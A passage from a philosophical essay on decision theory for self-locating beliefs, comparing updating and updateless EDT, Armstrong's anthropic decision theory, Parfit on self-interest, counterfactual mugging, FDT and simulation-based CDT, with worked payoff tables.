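The example is also very sensitive to detail. Suppose each person can see a number on the wall of her cubicle. Her evidence is then unique to her, as Ann's was in the charity problem, and under minimal SSA tails is ten times as likely as heads. If the links are unchanged, she accepts only when C is more than 54, compared with 4.5 without the number. Accepting is a good policy when C is more than 9, with or without the number.

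### How to group decisions

An EDT agent's bets therefore depend on whose choices she groups with her own. The table shows, for three of these cases, the most that an EDT agent who updates by SIA will risk to win $1. The figure for the calculator case applies if the copies with the opposite reading can bet too.

| | Grouped only with people who have her evidence | Also grouped with her counterparts | Limit under the best policy |
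|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | $9,801 | $99 | $99 |
| White and Black | $2 | $4 | $2 |
| Two statements | $1 | $2 | $1 |

Neither way of grouping is right every time.

The strictest proposal groups only choices made on exactly the same evidence. Tewolde and colleagues use this rule in their definition of an EDT equilibrium. Combined with minimal SSA, the proposal gives the right limit in all three cases. Conitzer explains why it works for simple bets. If White's choice gives her no evidence about Black's, she expects Black to win or lose the same amount whether she accepts or refuses, so that amount doesn't affect which option is better.

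But people are not like this. White knows that Black thinks as she does, and a different wall colour is no reason to ignore that. The strict rule can also lose money when the value of one choice depends on the others. In a game from Conitzer's companion paper, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If the awakenings are indistinguishable, an EDT agent presses Left every time and gets $200. Now suppose the three rooms are different colours, which she hadn't planned for. Under the strict rule, she treats her other two choices as fixed. If she thinks they match, she expects Right to earn her $100 more whether both are Left or both are Right, so she presses Right every time and gets only $100.

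**Symmetrical evidence.** Conitzer's own, more natural view is that White should expect Black to do what she does, because the twins' situations are mirror images. But for an agent who updates, this grouping leads to the sure loss. It is also hard to say how symmetrical the situations must be. If the bookmaker offered Black a cent more than White, their situations would no longer be symmetrical, but it would be absurd for White to conclude that her choice was no evidence about Black's.

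A broader proposal groups everyone who uses the same general method of deciding, whatever they know. This covers Black with her extra cent and the copies whose calculators show "false". However, the proposal needs a criterion for when two people are using the same method. In the discussion of Psy-Kosh's comment, Nesov says that how far different agents are running the same algorithm "remains magic" in the theories available at the time. Whether two people share a method also depends on how one describes it. "Accept this bet on waking in a white room" applies to almost nobody else, while "do whatever has the highest expected value after updating" applies to people facing very different bets.

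Armstrong (2011) approaches the problem using "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are related. If all ten people in the charity problem believe that every decider will give the same answer, and act on that belief, it comes true. He presents this as a practical way to secure certain gains, without claiming that it is the ideal decision theory. It seems sensible for people who can agree on a linking in advance, but strangers may start with different linkings, and then their beliefs might not come true.

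EDT requires only the probability that each other person will accept, given what the agent herself does. This probability can take any value, so EDT doesn't require groups. For some of these bets, the strength of the link between people's choices affects the decision only if the agent updates. If White uses the probabilities she had before anyone woke, accepting is worth −$1.50 × (1 + d), which is negative whether Black's choice is closely linked to hers or not linked at all.

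The charity problem is different because the donation depends on what the deciders do together. Suppose Ann uses the probabilities from before the toss but treats the other deciders as certain to say yes. In the cases where she is a decider, saying yes contributes 0.05 × 100 + 0.45 × 1,000 = $455 to the expected donation, and saying no contributes 0.05 × 700 = $35. She therefore says yes, as she would if she had updated. The earlier probabilities lead her to say no only if she also believes that the others will answer as she does.

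## Whose payoffs enter the sum

The ten people in the charity problem all wanted money for the same charity, and White and Black bet from a joint account, so they had to work out which choices went together but not whose winnings counted. Other selves don't share their winnings, and each may care only about what she gets.

Aims affect bets even when there are no copies. Suppose Ann guesses how a fair coin landed. She wins $100 if she correctly guesses heads, and two strangers win $100 each if she correctly guesses tails. A selfish Ann should guess heads and an altruistic Ann should guess tails, although both think heads is 50% likely.

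### A coupon for Sleeping Beauty

Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) applies this idea to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, a machine offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 on tails. The seller is a machine so that an altruistic Beauty doesn't have to consider its profits.

Beauty can't tell her awakenings apart, so she will do the same at each. On Sunday she can work out what a policy of buying at price x is worth:

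- If she values the total that her selves make: 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x
- If she values the average: 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x

Beauty should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound if she values the total, and below 1/2 if she values the average. At 60p, the policy's expected value is a gain of 10p by the first standard and a loss of 10p by the second. Either way, she believes that the coin is fair, that tails means two awakenings and that her choices will match. But someone who saw only the prices she accepts might take her for a thirder if she values the total and a halfer if she values the average.

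The average also depends on whom Beauty includes in it. If she includes m other people, who exist however the coin lands and don't bet, her highest price becomes (2 + 2m) / (4 + 3m). That is 50p when m is 0, about 57p when m is 1 and about 65p when m is 10, and it approaches 67p as m grows. This price, in pounds, equals the probability that maximal SSA gives to tails if Beauty counts the same people as observers. So the reference class problem for SSA has a counterpart in ethics, because anyone who values average welfare has to specify whose welfare to include.

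Someone who values the average payoff per person can look pessimistic about humanity's survival. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving some danger, and that 100 people will ever live if it does and 10 if it doesn't. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives, and another pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. The survival coupon is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 pence per person, and the other is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = 2.75 pence. She therefore prefers the unrelated coupon, although she thinks both are equally likely to pay. Armstrong uses this to explain away the Doomsday argument, which infers from SSA that humanity will probably die out soon.

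### Setting a price without SIA or SSA

Armstrong doubts that the usual kinds of evidence could decide between SIA and SSA. Long-run frequencies don't help, because the two sides disagree about whether to count awakenings or experiments. Beauty's bets don't help either, since they depend on her decision theory as well as her beliefs.

He therefore uses only what both sides accept: the probabilities an outsider would give, Beauty's aims, the fact that identical copies choose alike, and ordinary expected-value reasoning. He adds the principle that an agent can commit herself to a later choice, unless she will forget it or want something different. Beauty can then settle on a price on Sunday, before SIA and SSA give different probabilities.

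In the *incubator* version, a machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, in identical rooms, so there is no Sunday on which to make a plan. Armstrong argues that the origin of a problem shouldn't matter if the agents, options, probabilities and consequences are the same. If Beauty had also forgotten her life before Monday, and someone offered to sell her those memories for long enough to make her decision, she shouldn't buy them, because nothing in them would help. So the people in the incubator should choose as if an earlier Beauty had made the plan for them.

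An updating agent is most likely to object here. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni complains that people defend views about self-location by pointing to losses over time, even when no earlier self existed who could have wanted to prevent them. A person who has just come into existence has no plan from Sunday to follow. Armstrong avoids the choice between SIA and SSA, but he has to choose between ex ante and interim value. An EDT agent who values the total and updates by SIA would pay up to 80p for the coupon, because (1/3) × (−x) + (2/3) × 2(1 − x) is positive for any x below 4/5. If she valued the average, she would pay up to 67p, which is also the limit for someone who values the total and follows the best policy.

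Armstrong also concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems, but the coupon example doesn't require so strong a conclusion. Ann's guess about the coin also depended on her aims, and nobody would infer from this that the coin had no probability of landing heads. One can accept Armstrong's prices and still ask how confident Beauty should be.

### Two ways to be selfish

Identical copies can have the same selfish aim and still want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. It is hard to say what a selfish person wants, because she must care about some future self to have any reason to act, and there is more than one way to decide which future selves are hers.

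The two people in the incubator are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one of them, and each is equally likely to be chosen. If it lands tails, the machine creates both. The table gives the value of each outcome to Sleeping Beauty if everyone buys the coupon at price x.

| Her aim | Heads, only she exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Buys below |
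|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| "Physically" selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| "Psychologically" selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about one particular body, so she assigns no value to a world containing only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind. If only Snow White exists, she counts Snow White's loss as her own, but if both exist, she counts only herself. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", and that agents who can change their definition of it will want to.

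The physically selfish woman has the advantage that she can update on her own existence without changing her limit. When she wakes and learns that she exists, she can rule out the world that contains only Snow White, which raises her probability for tails to 2/3. The coupon is then worth 2/3 − x to her, which gives the same limit as before because the world she rules out contributed nothing to her sum and she counts only one coupon on tails. This fits a suggestion by a commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that this kind of updating may be correct for people with *indexical* values, which refer to "me" or "now".

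The definition of selfishness also matters for the Presumptuous Philosopher, Nick Bostrom's objection to SIA. Physics is compatible with either a small universe or one with a trillion trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who uses SIA is almost certain that the universe is the large one, whatever the experiments show. Armstrong supposes that the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion, who all bet alike. A philosopher who values everyone's total winnings should then bet on the large universe at a trillion trillion to one. These odds seem less absurd if they reflect how many people would win, not how sure he is. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher should accept only even odds. By the sums in the table, that is true only if he is psychologically selfish. If he is physically selfish, and any of the philosophers could have been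 the only one in the small universe, he should bet at the same odds as the altruist.

### The two-copy button

One of Christiano's examples distinguishes what a self controls from what she cares about. A machine splits a woman into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses hers, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses hers, nothing happens. Neither copy knows yet whether she is A or B.

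Each copy thinks she is equally likely to be A or B. If she is selfish, follows EDT and expects the other to do as she does, pressing is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = $0.50 to her, so she presses. A selfish CDT copy would not press on her own, because her button can only cost her money. But she would sign an agreement that bound them both to press, because it would also be worth $0.50 to her.

Then each copy sees her letter. The table gives the value of pressing to an EDT agent.

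| What she counts | Before she sees her letter | After she sees "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Her own money | +$0.50 | −$1 |
| Both copies' money | +$1 | +$1 |

A selfish A now has no reason to press. EDT can't give her one, because B's button does nothing, so she would gain nothing even if she were certain that B would copy her. A selfish prisoner can stay silent because her silence is good news about her own sentence, but A gets no such news by pressing. She has complete control over whether B gets the $2, so whether she has a reason to press depends only on whether she cares about B's payoff.

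Christiano therefore suggests that being updateless is partly a matter of values or identity. An updateless A still cares about the copy who saw a different letter, whereas an ordinary selfish A has stopped caring. He compares this to how his own concerns change. If he thinks at 7 a.m. that a bell is 50% likely to ring at 8, he doesn't mind whether he stubs his toe in the world where it rings or the world where it doesn't. Once he has heard the bell, he would much rather stub his toe in the world where it didn't ring.

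The natural explanation, that he only ever cared about himself and has now learned which world he is in, is harder to apply when both of his future selves will exist. Suppose a machine copies him at 7 and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell. Just before the copying, he knows that both copies will exist, and he cares about both. Just after 8, each cares mainly about himself. Someone could insist that he always cared about "the real me" and didn't know which copy that was. Christiano replies that either the man's aims have changed or the phrase now refers to someone else, and that it makes no difference which we say.

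On this view, A is more like Ann in June, who no longer wanted what she had wanted in January, than like Ann reading her detector. If the copies can press only after they see their letters, each would pay up to 50 cents beforehand to bind them both. Once A has seen her letter, she has no more reason to restore her old concerns than Ann had in June.

The forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

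- It values only its own perceptions.
- It has fixed values that include a detailed description of itself.
- It starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The last of these behaves like A. The post argues that only an agent with fixed values would be content to stay as it is, and that humans can't have started out that way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself. If that is right, ordinary selfishness involves some conflict between earlier and later selves even without a copying machine.

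However, a change of values can't explain every case. Ann wanted the charity to have as much money as possible both before and after she learned that she was a decider. Yet if she followed EDT and updated, she broke an agreement that everyone had good reason to make. One could still describe her updating as a change in values, because expected value depends only on probability multiplied by value, so doubling a world's probability has the same effect as caring twice as much about what happens there. But in the calculator bet, Ann would then have to care 99 times as much about each dollar if X is true as if it is false, and nobody who simply wants her copies to have more money has that aim.

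In the calculator case, Christiano blames the double counting and doesn't appeal to values. He considers this diagnosis more secure than his suggestion about values.

### Persons and times

If A cares so little about B, who shares her whole past, why should she care about her own future self? Derek Parfit raised a similar difficulty for the *self-interest theory*, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever makes her own life go best as a whole. On this view, she may favour herself over other people but not today over next year.

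In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that this combination can be attacked from two sides. A moralist may ask a self-interested woman to give up some happiness so that someone else can have more. She answers that the other person's happiness isn't hers. But then why should she give up something she wants now for the sake of aims that aren't hers now? If she says that her future aims already give her reasons, because reasons extend over time, the moralist can say that they extend over persons too. Rabinowicz (2016) summarises Parfit as thinking that we should be partial in both respects or in neither.

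Parfit supports this with an analogy between "I" and "now". Someone deciding what to do asks "What should I do now?", so if a person can have a reason that nobody else has, they can also have a reason at one time that they don't have at other times.

A theory that is impartial in both respects counts everyone's good equally at all times. The theory that allows both kinds of partiality is the *present-aim theory*, on which a person has most reason to do what best achieves her present aims. *Parfit's P* points out that this is a class of theories. The *instrumental* version takes a person's present desires as they are. Parfit prefers the *critical* version, which disregards irrational desires and may hold that reason requires certain other desires.

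Both versions of the present-aim theory can give weight to a person's future as well as their present experience. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end for good in a minute. He can press a button to stop it at once, but it will then return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Only someone who cared about nothing but the present moment would press. Most people care now about the next fifty years, so under the present-aim theory they should wait. The theory also allows for aims that have nothing to do with one's own good. On the critical version, a man who chooses a painful death to save several others can be acting rationally, even though he knows it is worse for him.

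Ann's bonus shows how the theories treat a later self. In June she can spend the money on a weekend away worth 60 units of enjoyment, or save it for a December trip worth 100, which she now counts at half weight. Suppose she could also give it to a stranger she doesn't care about, who would get 150 units from it.

| | Spend it | Save it | Give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest theory | 60 | **100** | 0 |
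| Present-aim theory (instrumental) | **60** | 50 | 0 |
| Impartial theory | 60 | 100 | **150** |

The self-interest theory counts Ann's enjoyment in December in full, however little she cares about it in June. The instrumental version of the present-aim theory counts it only as much as she cares about it in June. The impartial theory counts it in full, but no more than the stranger's. Parfit says the critical version of the present-aim theory could require Ann to care equally about all parts of her life, without requiring this to be her strongest concern. She would then have more reason to choose the December trip than the weekend away, but she could still rationally put something else above both.

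Copies are awkward for the self-interest theory because its answer depends on whether a copy is a later self or another person. If Beauty's two awakenings belong to one life, she should count both coupons. The two women in the incubator should each count only their own. The theory has no obvious answer for a woman about to become both A and B. Under the present-aim theory, the payoffs she should count depend only on what she cares about now, and under the impartial theory they depend on neither her concerns nor whether the copies are her later selves.

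A defender of self-interest can reply that people are separate in a way that the parts of one life are not. Henry Sidgwick, whom Parfit quotes, called the distinction between individuals "real and fundamental". Parfit grants that times don't resemble people and that his analogy is only formal. He thinks the reply depends on a common-sense view of personal identity, which he later rejects. The reply seems reasonable for ordinary lives but not for A and B, who continue the same life equally well.

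Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show which alternative to adopt. Rabinowicz reads Parfit as choosing impartiality in both respects, while *Parfit's P* quotes him telling readers to "accept the Critical Present-aim Theory". The two are compatible, because that theory could include the claim that reason requires impartial concern.

### When everyone shares one aim

If all the selves share the same impartial aim, A presses her button whether or not she has seen her letter. Ann in June agrees with Ann in January, and nobody needs to know whether a copy is a later self or another person. But impartiality doesn't fully specify the aim, because Beauty must still choose between the total and the average before she can price the coupon.

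A shared aim also doesn't settle which choices to evaluate together. When Ann forgot which safe she had used, both of her selves wanted the same money, but they could still get stuck on the worse plan. A shared aim doesn't settle which probabilities to use either. DiGiovanni accepts that a person's earlier and later selves mostly share values, but he denies that this obliges a later self to follow the earlier one's plan.

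An EDT agent who updates can do worse if she cares about her copies too. If Ann cared only about her own winnings in the calculator bet, she would stop at the right limit of $99, even after updating. Because she cares about all the copies, she takes bets on which they lose money.

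## Policies: counting selves in situations that did not arise

The copies who lost money on the calculator bet and the ten people who wanted to help a charity all existed. An updateless agent also gives weight to people she might have been but now knows she isn't.

She differs from an updating agent in where the evidence enters her calculation. Suppose Ann has seen evidence e and is considering an act a. If she follows EDT, she can rank her options in either of two ways, where E is an expected value calculated from her prior probabilities:

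- Updating: E(value | I have seen e, and I do a)
- Updateless: E(value | anyone like me who sees e does a)

Under the updating formula, Ann gives no weight to worlds in which she doesn't see e. The updateless formula uses e only to describe the person who acts, so worlds where nobody sees e keep their prior weight. Those worlds affect the ranking if what someone who saw e would do makes a difference there.

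An updateless agent can still use what she learns. Ann's best policy with the coin detector was to bet only if it read "heads", so an updateless Ann looks at the detector and bets accordingly.

The updateless formula ranks one instruction at a time, which isn't always enough. When Ann locked money in one of two safes and forgot which, she could get stuck locking it in the left safe and opening that one, because she could do better only by changing both instructions together. A fully updateless agent therefore compares whole policies. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this *policy selection*.

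### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tells Ann that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
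|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is the better policy when judged before the toss. But Ann first hears of the game after the coin has landed, and by then paying just costs her $100. Nesov stipulates that she will never meet Omega again and that no other version of her, in some parallel world, gets the $10,000.

The prediction barely has to be better than a guess. If Omega is right with probability r whichever policy Ann has, paying beats refusing beforehand by:

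0.5 × 10,000 × (2r − 1) − 0.5 × 100

This is positive when r is above 50.5%.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, Ann should refuse under CDT and EDT but pay under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes one box because doing so is evidence that the box is full. But Ann already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying can't be evidence that she will gain anything.

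A symmetrical version of the case is a problem for CDT, but it doesn't show that Ann should pay in the original. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives Ann $10,000 if she would have paid on the other side. Someone who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. But an updating EDT agent can pay in this version too, because if paying on tails is a good sign that she would have paid on heads, it is also a good sign that Omega will give her $10,000.

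One commenter on Nesov's post invents a rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let a be the prior probability of meeting Omega and b the prior probability of meeting No-mega. A policy of paying is worth 4,950a and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000b, so Ann should refuse if No-mega is more than about half as likely as Omega. Another commenter objects that No-mega hardly matters once Omega has appeared. An updating agent can say that, but an updateless agent has to use the probabilities from before anyone appeared. Ann can reasonably think that honest predictors who ask for money are more common than ones who reward refusal, but her decision still depends on the prior probability of meeting No-mega, even though she never met it.

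### Is the agent an algorithm?

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, also favours paying in cases like this, but for a different reason. An FDT agent thinks of herself as a procedure that turns situations into choices. She asks what would happen if the procedure gave a certain output wherever it runs, including in a predictor's model of her. An updateless EDT agent doesn't need to think of herself this way, because she asks only what else would probably be true, according to her prior, if someone in her position paid.

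Whether an agent should update is separate from whether it is an algorithm. A commenter on DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* describes a version of FDT for time-slices that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction depends on the same procedure as the choice, but refuses to pay Omega after seeing tails. The table compares the theories. In its smoking case, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and the woman can't detect the gene's influence on her before she chooses.

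| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Smoke | Refuse |
| EDT, updating | One box | Abstain | Refuse |
| EDT, updateless | One box | Abstain | Pay |
| FDT for time-slices | One box | Smoke | Refuse |
| FDT, choosing policies | One box | Smoke | Pay |

DiGiovanni thinks too much of FDT's appeal comes from giving the answers many people find intuitive in the first two cases. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, he says that he seems to be just a human, not an algorithm. There may be good independent arguments for the algorithmic view, but people who adopt it because it lets them cooperate with a twin are choosing a theory of what they are to fit a conclusion about what to do. In the comments on his earlier essay, he says that he can infer from his own deliberation what similar beings are probably doing, but he sees no reason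 to regard himself as the same agent as them.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to how FDT evaluates options. Suppose Ann's procedure in fact outputs "refuse". To evaluate paying, she must suppose that it outputs "pay", which is mathematically false, like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so she could conclude both that Omega would reward her and that it wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of how to reason from such suppositions. It is also unclear whether Ann should hold fixed what the procedure outputs in other situations. If she doesn't, she might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. Schwarz asks why she couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who pays, since there could be such people.

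Schwarz also thinks some of FDT's recommendations are insane. Suppose a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options.

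The $1 price makes FDT look worse than it is. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of refusing is better beforehand only if people who refuse are blackmailed less than a millionth as often as people who pay. If the blackmailer makes mistakes more often than that, FDT recommends paying, as Schwarz does. If the demand were for $10,000, refusing would be the better policy as long as refusers were blackmailed less than 1% as often. The few refusers blackmailed by mistake would be ruined to save $10,000, and Schwarz's complaint would still apply to them.

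In another of his examples, a woman knows that having children would make her life miserable, though still worth living. She has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose her life is worth 100 to her without children, 20 with them, and 0 if she never exists, and there is a 90% chance that her father decided as she does. She exists only if he chose to have children, so a policy of having them is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, and a policy of not having them is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. Under FDT, she should therefore have children and be miserable, although she already exists and would still exist if she decided not to have them.

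The trouble comes from ranking options as if she didn't know that she had been born. It isn't only with algorithms, because an updateless EDT agent who shares her beliefs about her father gets the same answer.

Defenders of FDT say its followers end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on what one compares. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, people known to refuse may do better because they face fewer threats, although someone could also punish followers of FDT. An engineer who wanted an agent to resist blackmail could instead build a CDT agent so proud that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than pay.

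### Becoming someone who pays

The main argument for policies doesn't depend on what an agent is. If Ann expected to meet Omega tomorrow, she would want to make sure today that she would pay, and she would spend up to $4,950 to do so. Nesov suggests a contract under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses, so on tails she would choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000. An agent that could rewrite itself could, without a contract, become one that pays. A theory seems flawed if its followers would use it to decide to stop following it.

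Some AI researchers study this by asking which systems would leave themselves unchanged. Roughly, a property *tiles* if an agent that has it would keep it when modifying itself. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

This flaw can occur even when an agent carries out all her plans. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Martín Soto, 2024) called CDT and EDT dynamically unstable because their followers want to commit to paying and then don't pay. A commenter pointed out that a sophisticated chooser predicts she will refuse, so she never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. Soto explained that he calls a theory stable if its followers never need commitments. The sophisticated chooser's theory still fails that test, because before the toss she would rather follow a different one.

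DiGiovanni accepts that Ann should make herself a payer if she gets the chance before the toss. But that is a reason to commit herself from now on, and it doesn't follow that she should act as if she had made a commitment she never made. Once the coin has landed tails, becoming a payer can only cost her money.

One might answer that people often hold themselves to plans just by intending to. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni argues that ordinary intentions work because little changes between the plan and the act, or because the later self has her own reasons to comply. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to turn back, and someone who has promised to keep a secret will feel guilty if she tells it. He finds it much harder to imagine feeling bad about taking both of two transparent boxes, one holding a million dollars and the other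 a thousand. He worries that people who claim to have committed themselves in such cases have only formed an intention, so they make the sacrifice a commitment requires without having been reliable enough to earn its benefit.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a "generalized precommitment", in which a person commits now to acting well across a class of such situations. This would cover every counterfactual mugging Ann could face, including ones she hasn't thought of, except those where she already knows how the coin landed. She can make the commitment without changing the theory she uses today, because making it has the highest expected value by her present probabilities.

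Whether those remaining cases count against a theory depends partly on whether inability to commit is a good excuse. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that leading people to disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only when they can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) because it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. The defence would excuse Ann for refusing Omega, since her only problem was that she heard about the game too late to commit. But rejecting it doesn't show that she should pay, because she could regret that she wasn't committed and still have no reason to give away $100.

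### Which prior?

Someone who thinks that Ann should act as if she had committed earlier has to specify how much earlier. If a prior gives heads a probability of h, the policy of paying is worth:

10,000h − 100(1 − h)

This is positive when h is above 1/101, or just under 1%. So Ann should pay unless tails is practically certain under the relevant prior.

Ann once assigned a probability of one half to yesterday's coin landing heads. But suppose Omega tossed the coin long before anyone was born, and the sky would now be green if it had landed heads. Ann has known that the sky is blue for as long as she has known anything about the sky. To justify paying, she would have to use a prior that she may never have held.

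DiGiovanni thinks an agent who becomes updateless should use the prior she holds at that moment. In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, the person who wrote *Where do selfish values come from?* argues that this stopping point is less natural than it looks. Suppose DiGiovanni isn't yet sure that being updateless is right. He could resolve that, if he ever becomes convinced, he will adopt the prior he has today instead of the one he has by then. But once convinced, he could also reason that his 15-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about the idea. He could then correct that historical accident by adopting the prior he had at 15.

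The commenter adds that a formal decision theory would settle this for an agent that already followed one. Humans are persuaded by philosophical ideas, and philosophers haven't settled which prior people should adopt.

DiGiovanni replies that there is no mistake to correct. A hypothetical earlier self might have wanted him to act differently, but that isn't his perspective now. He also doubts that backdating the prior would always work. If the aim is to cooperate with people who are now in a similar position to him, his choice may no longer be closely correlated with theirs by the time he acts. Another commenter asks whether he would want his ten-year-old self to have been able to settle his decisions for life.

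DiGiovanni's stopping point has the advantage that someone is actually in that position and has a reason to commit. But it makes a person's later decisions depend on when she happened to hear about updatelessness. Ann pays if she commits the day before Omega's toss, but not if she commits the day after hearing the result. DiGiovanni can accept this because he sees a commitment as something a person does at a particular time. Someone who thinks that paying was right all along will find it harder to accept.

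### A causal agent who might be a prediction

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent could reach the best ex ante policy by changing her beliefs about where she is. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating her. When she sees the boxes, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. With a probability of one half for each, taking one box is better by:

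0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

This assumes that the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. If each wanted money only for herself, the simulated agent would have no reason to help the real one.

The method also works for a predictor who is right 75% of the time. He tosses a coin. On heads, he fills the box at random. On tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent then has one decision to make after heads and two after tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. With thirding, she gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, so one box is better by:

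1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ $332,667

She expects to make 1.5 decisions on average, and 1.5 × 332,667 is about $499,000, which is the difference in expected value between the two policies when calculated beforehand. The absent-minded driver's calculations matched in the same way.

Similar reasoning could persuade a CDT agent to pay Omega. Omega asks the real Ann for $100 if the coin lands tails, and simulates asking her if it lands heads. When Ann hears the request, she is therefore equally likely to be real or simulated, and paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. Because she doesn't know that the coin landed tails, she no longer has to care about a world that doesn't exist to justify paying.

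But not every prediction involves a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything she believes will act exactly as she does. They also ask how far the method extends when the match isn't exact. In their example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

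| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| **Dorothea cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Dorothea defects** | 5 | 2 |

The numbers are Dorothea's payoffs. If she cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability F(p). Cooper and colleagues call F the *dependence function*. In the first version of the case, it is:

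F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea's expected payoff is then 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p). Always cooperating and always defecting each give about 2.08. The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which gives about 2.19.

The formula for F describes what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times, then with probability 5/6 did what most of the simulations did, and otherwise did the opposite. Over two awakenings, there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Using a generalised form of thirding, Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real. If she then follows CDT, she can be content with the best ex ante policy.

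In the second version, F(p) is √(0.8p + 0.1), and no fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly. Cooper and colleagues offer three ways to deal with such cases:

- If F is continuous, some series of simulation models comes closer and closer to the real problem. The best policies in the models then approach best policies in the original.
- If F is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, a model can reproduce how F behaves near the policy Dorothea is considering. The model itself then depends on her policy.
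- Under the same condition, she can assign self-locating beliefs directly, without supposing that anyone simulates her. Cooper and colleagues call this rule *Generalised Generalised Thirding*.

They prove that, under either of the last two approaches, a CDT agent could follow any policy with the best ex ante value. This doesn't guarantee that she will, because she could also follow a worse policy that no single change would improve, as with the two safes.

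The approach fails when a tiny change in the agent's policy causes a jump in what others do. For instance, a predictor might fill a box only for people who are certain to take just that box. Cooper and colleagues show that in some such cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT compatible with the best policy. The results also require the other parties to make each choice independently once their policies are fixed. The version of CDT involved works badly when the agent can't randomise.

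Even where the method succeeds, Dorothea's main reason for thinking that she is probably in her sister's head is that this belief leads a causal agent to the right policy. DiGiovanni's complaint about adjusting beliefs to produce good bets seems to apply here too, unless there really are simulations or some independent reason to identify with a prediction.

### Building a prior without learning

So far Ann has always had a prior to go back to. In 2026 Finnveden raised the problem that he has no complete and consistent prior, and that to construct one he would have to work out what follows from what. But the bets on two mathematical statements suggest that an EDT agent shouldn't update on proofs either. So to construct his prior, he seems to need a kind of reasoning that he mustn't use once he has it.

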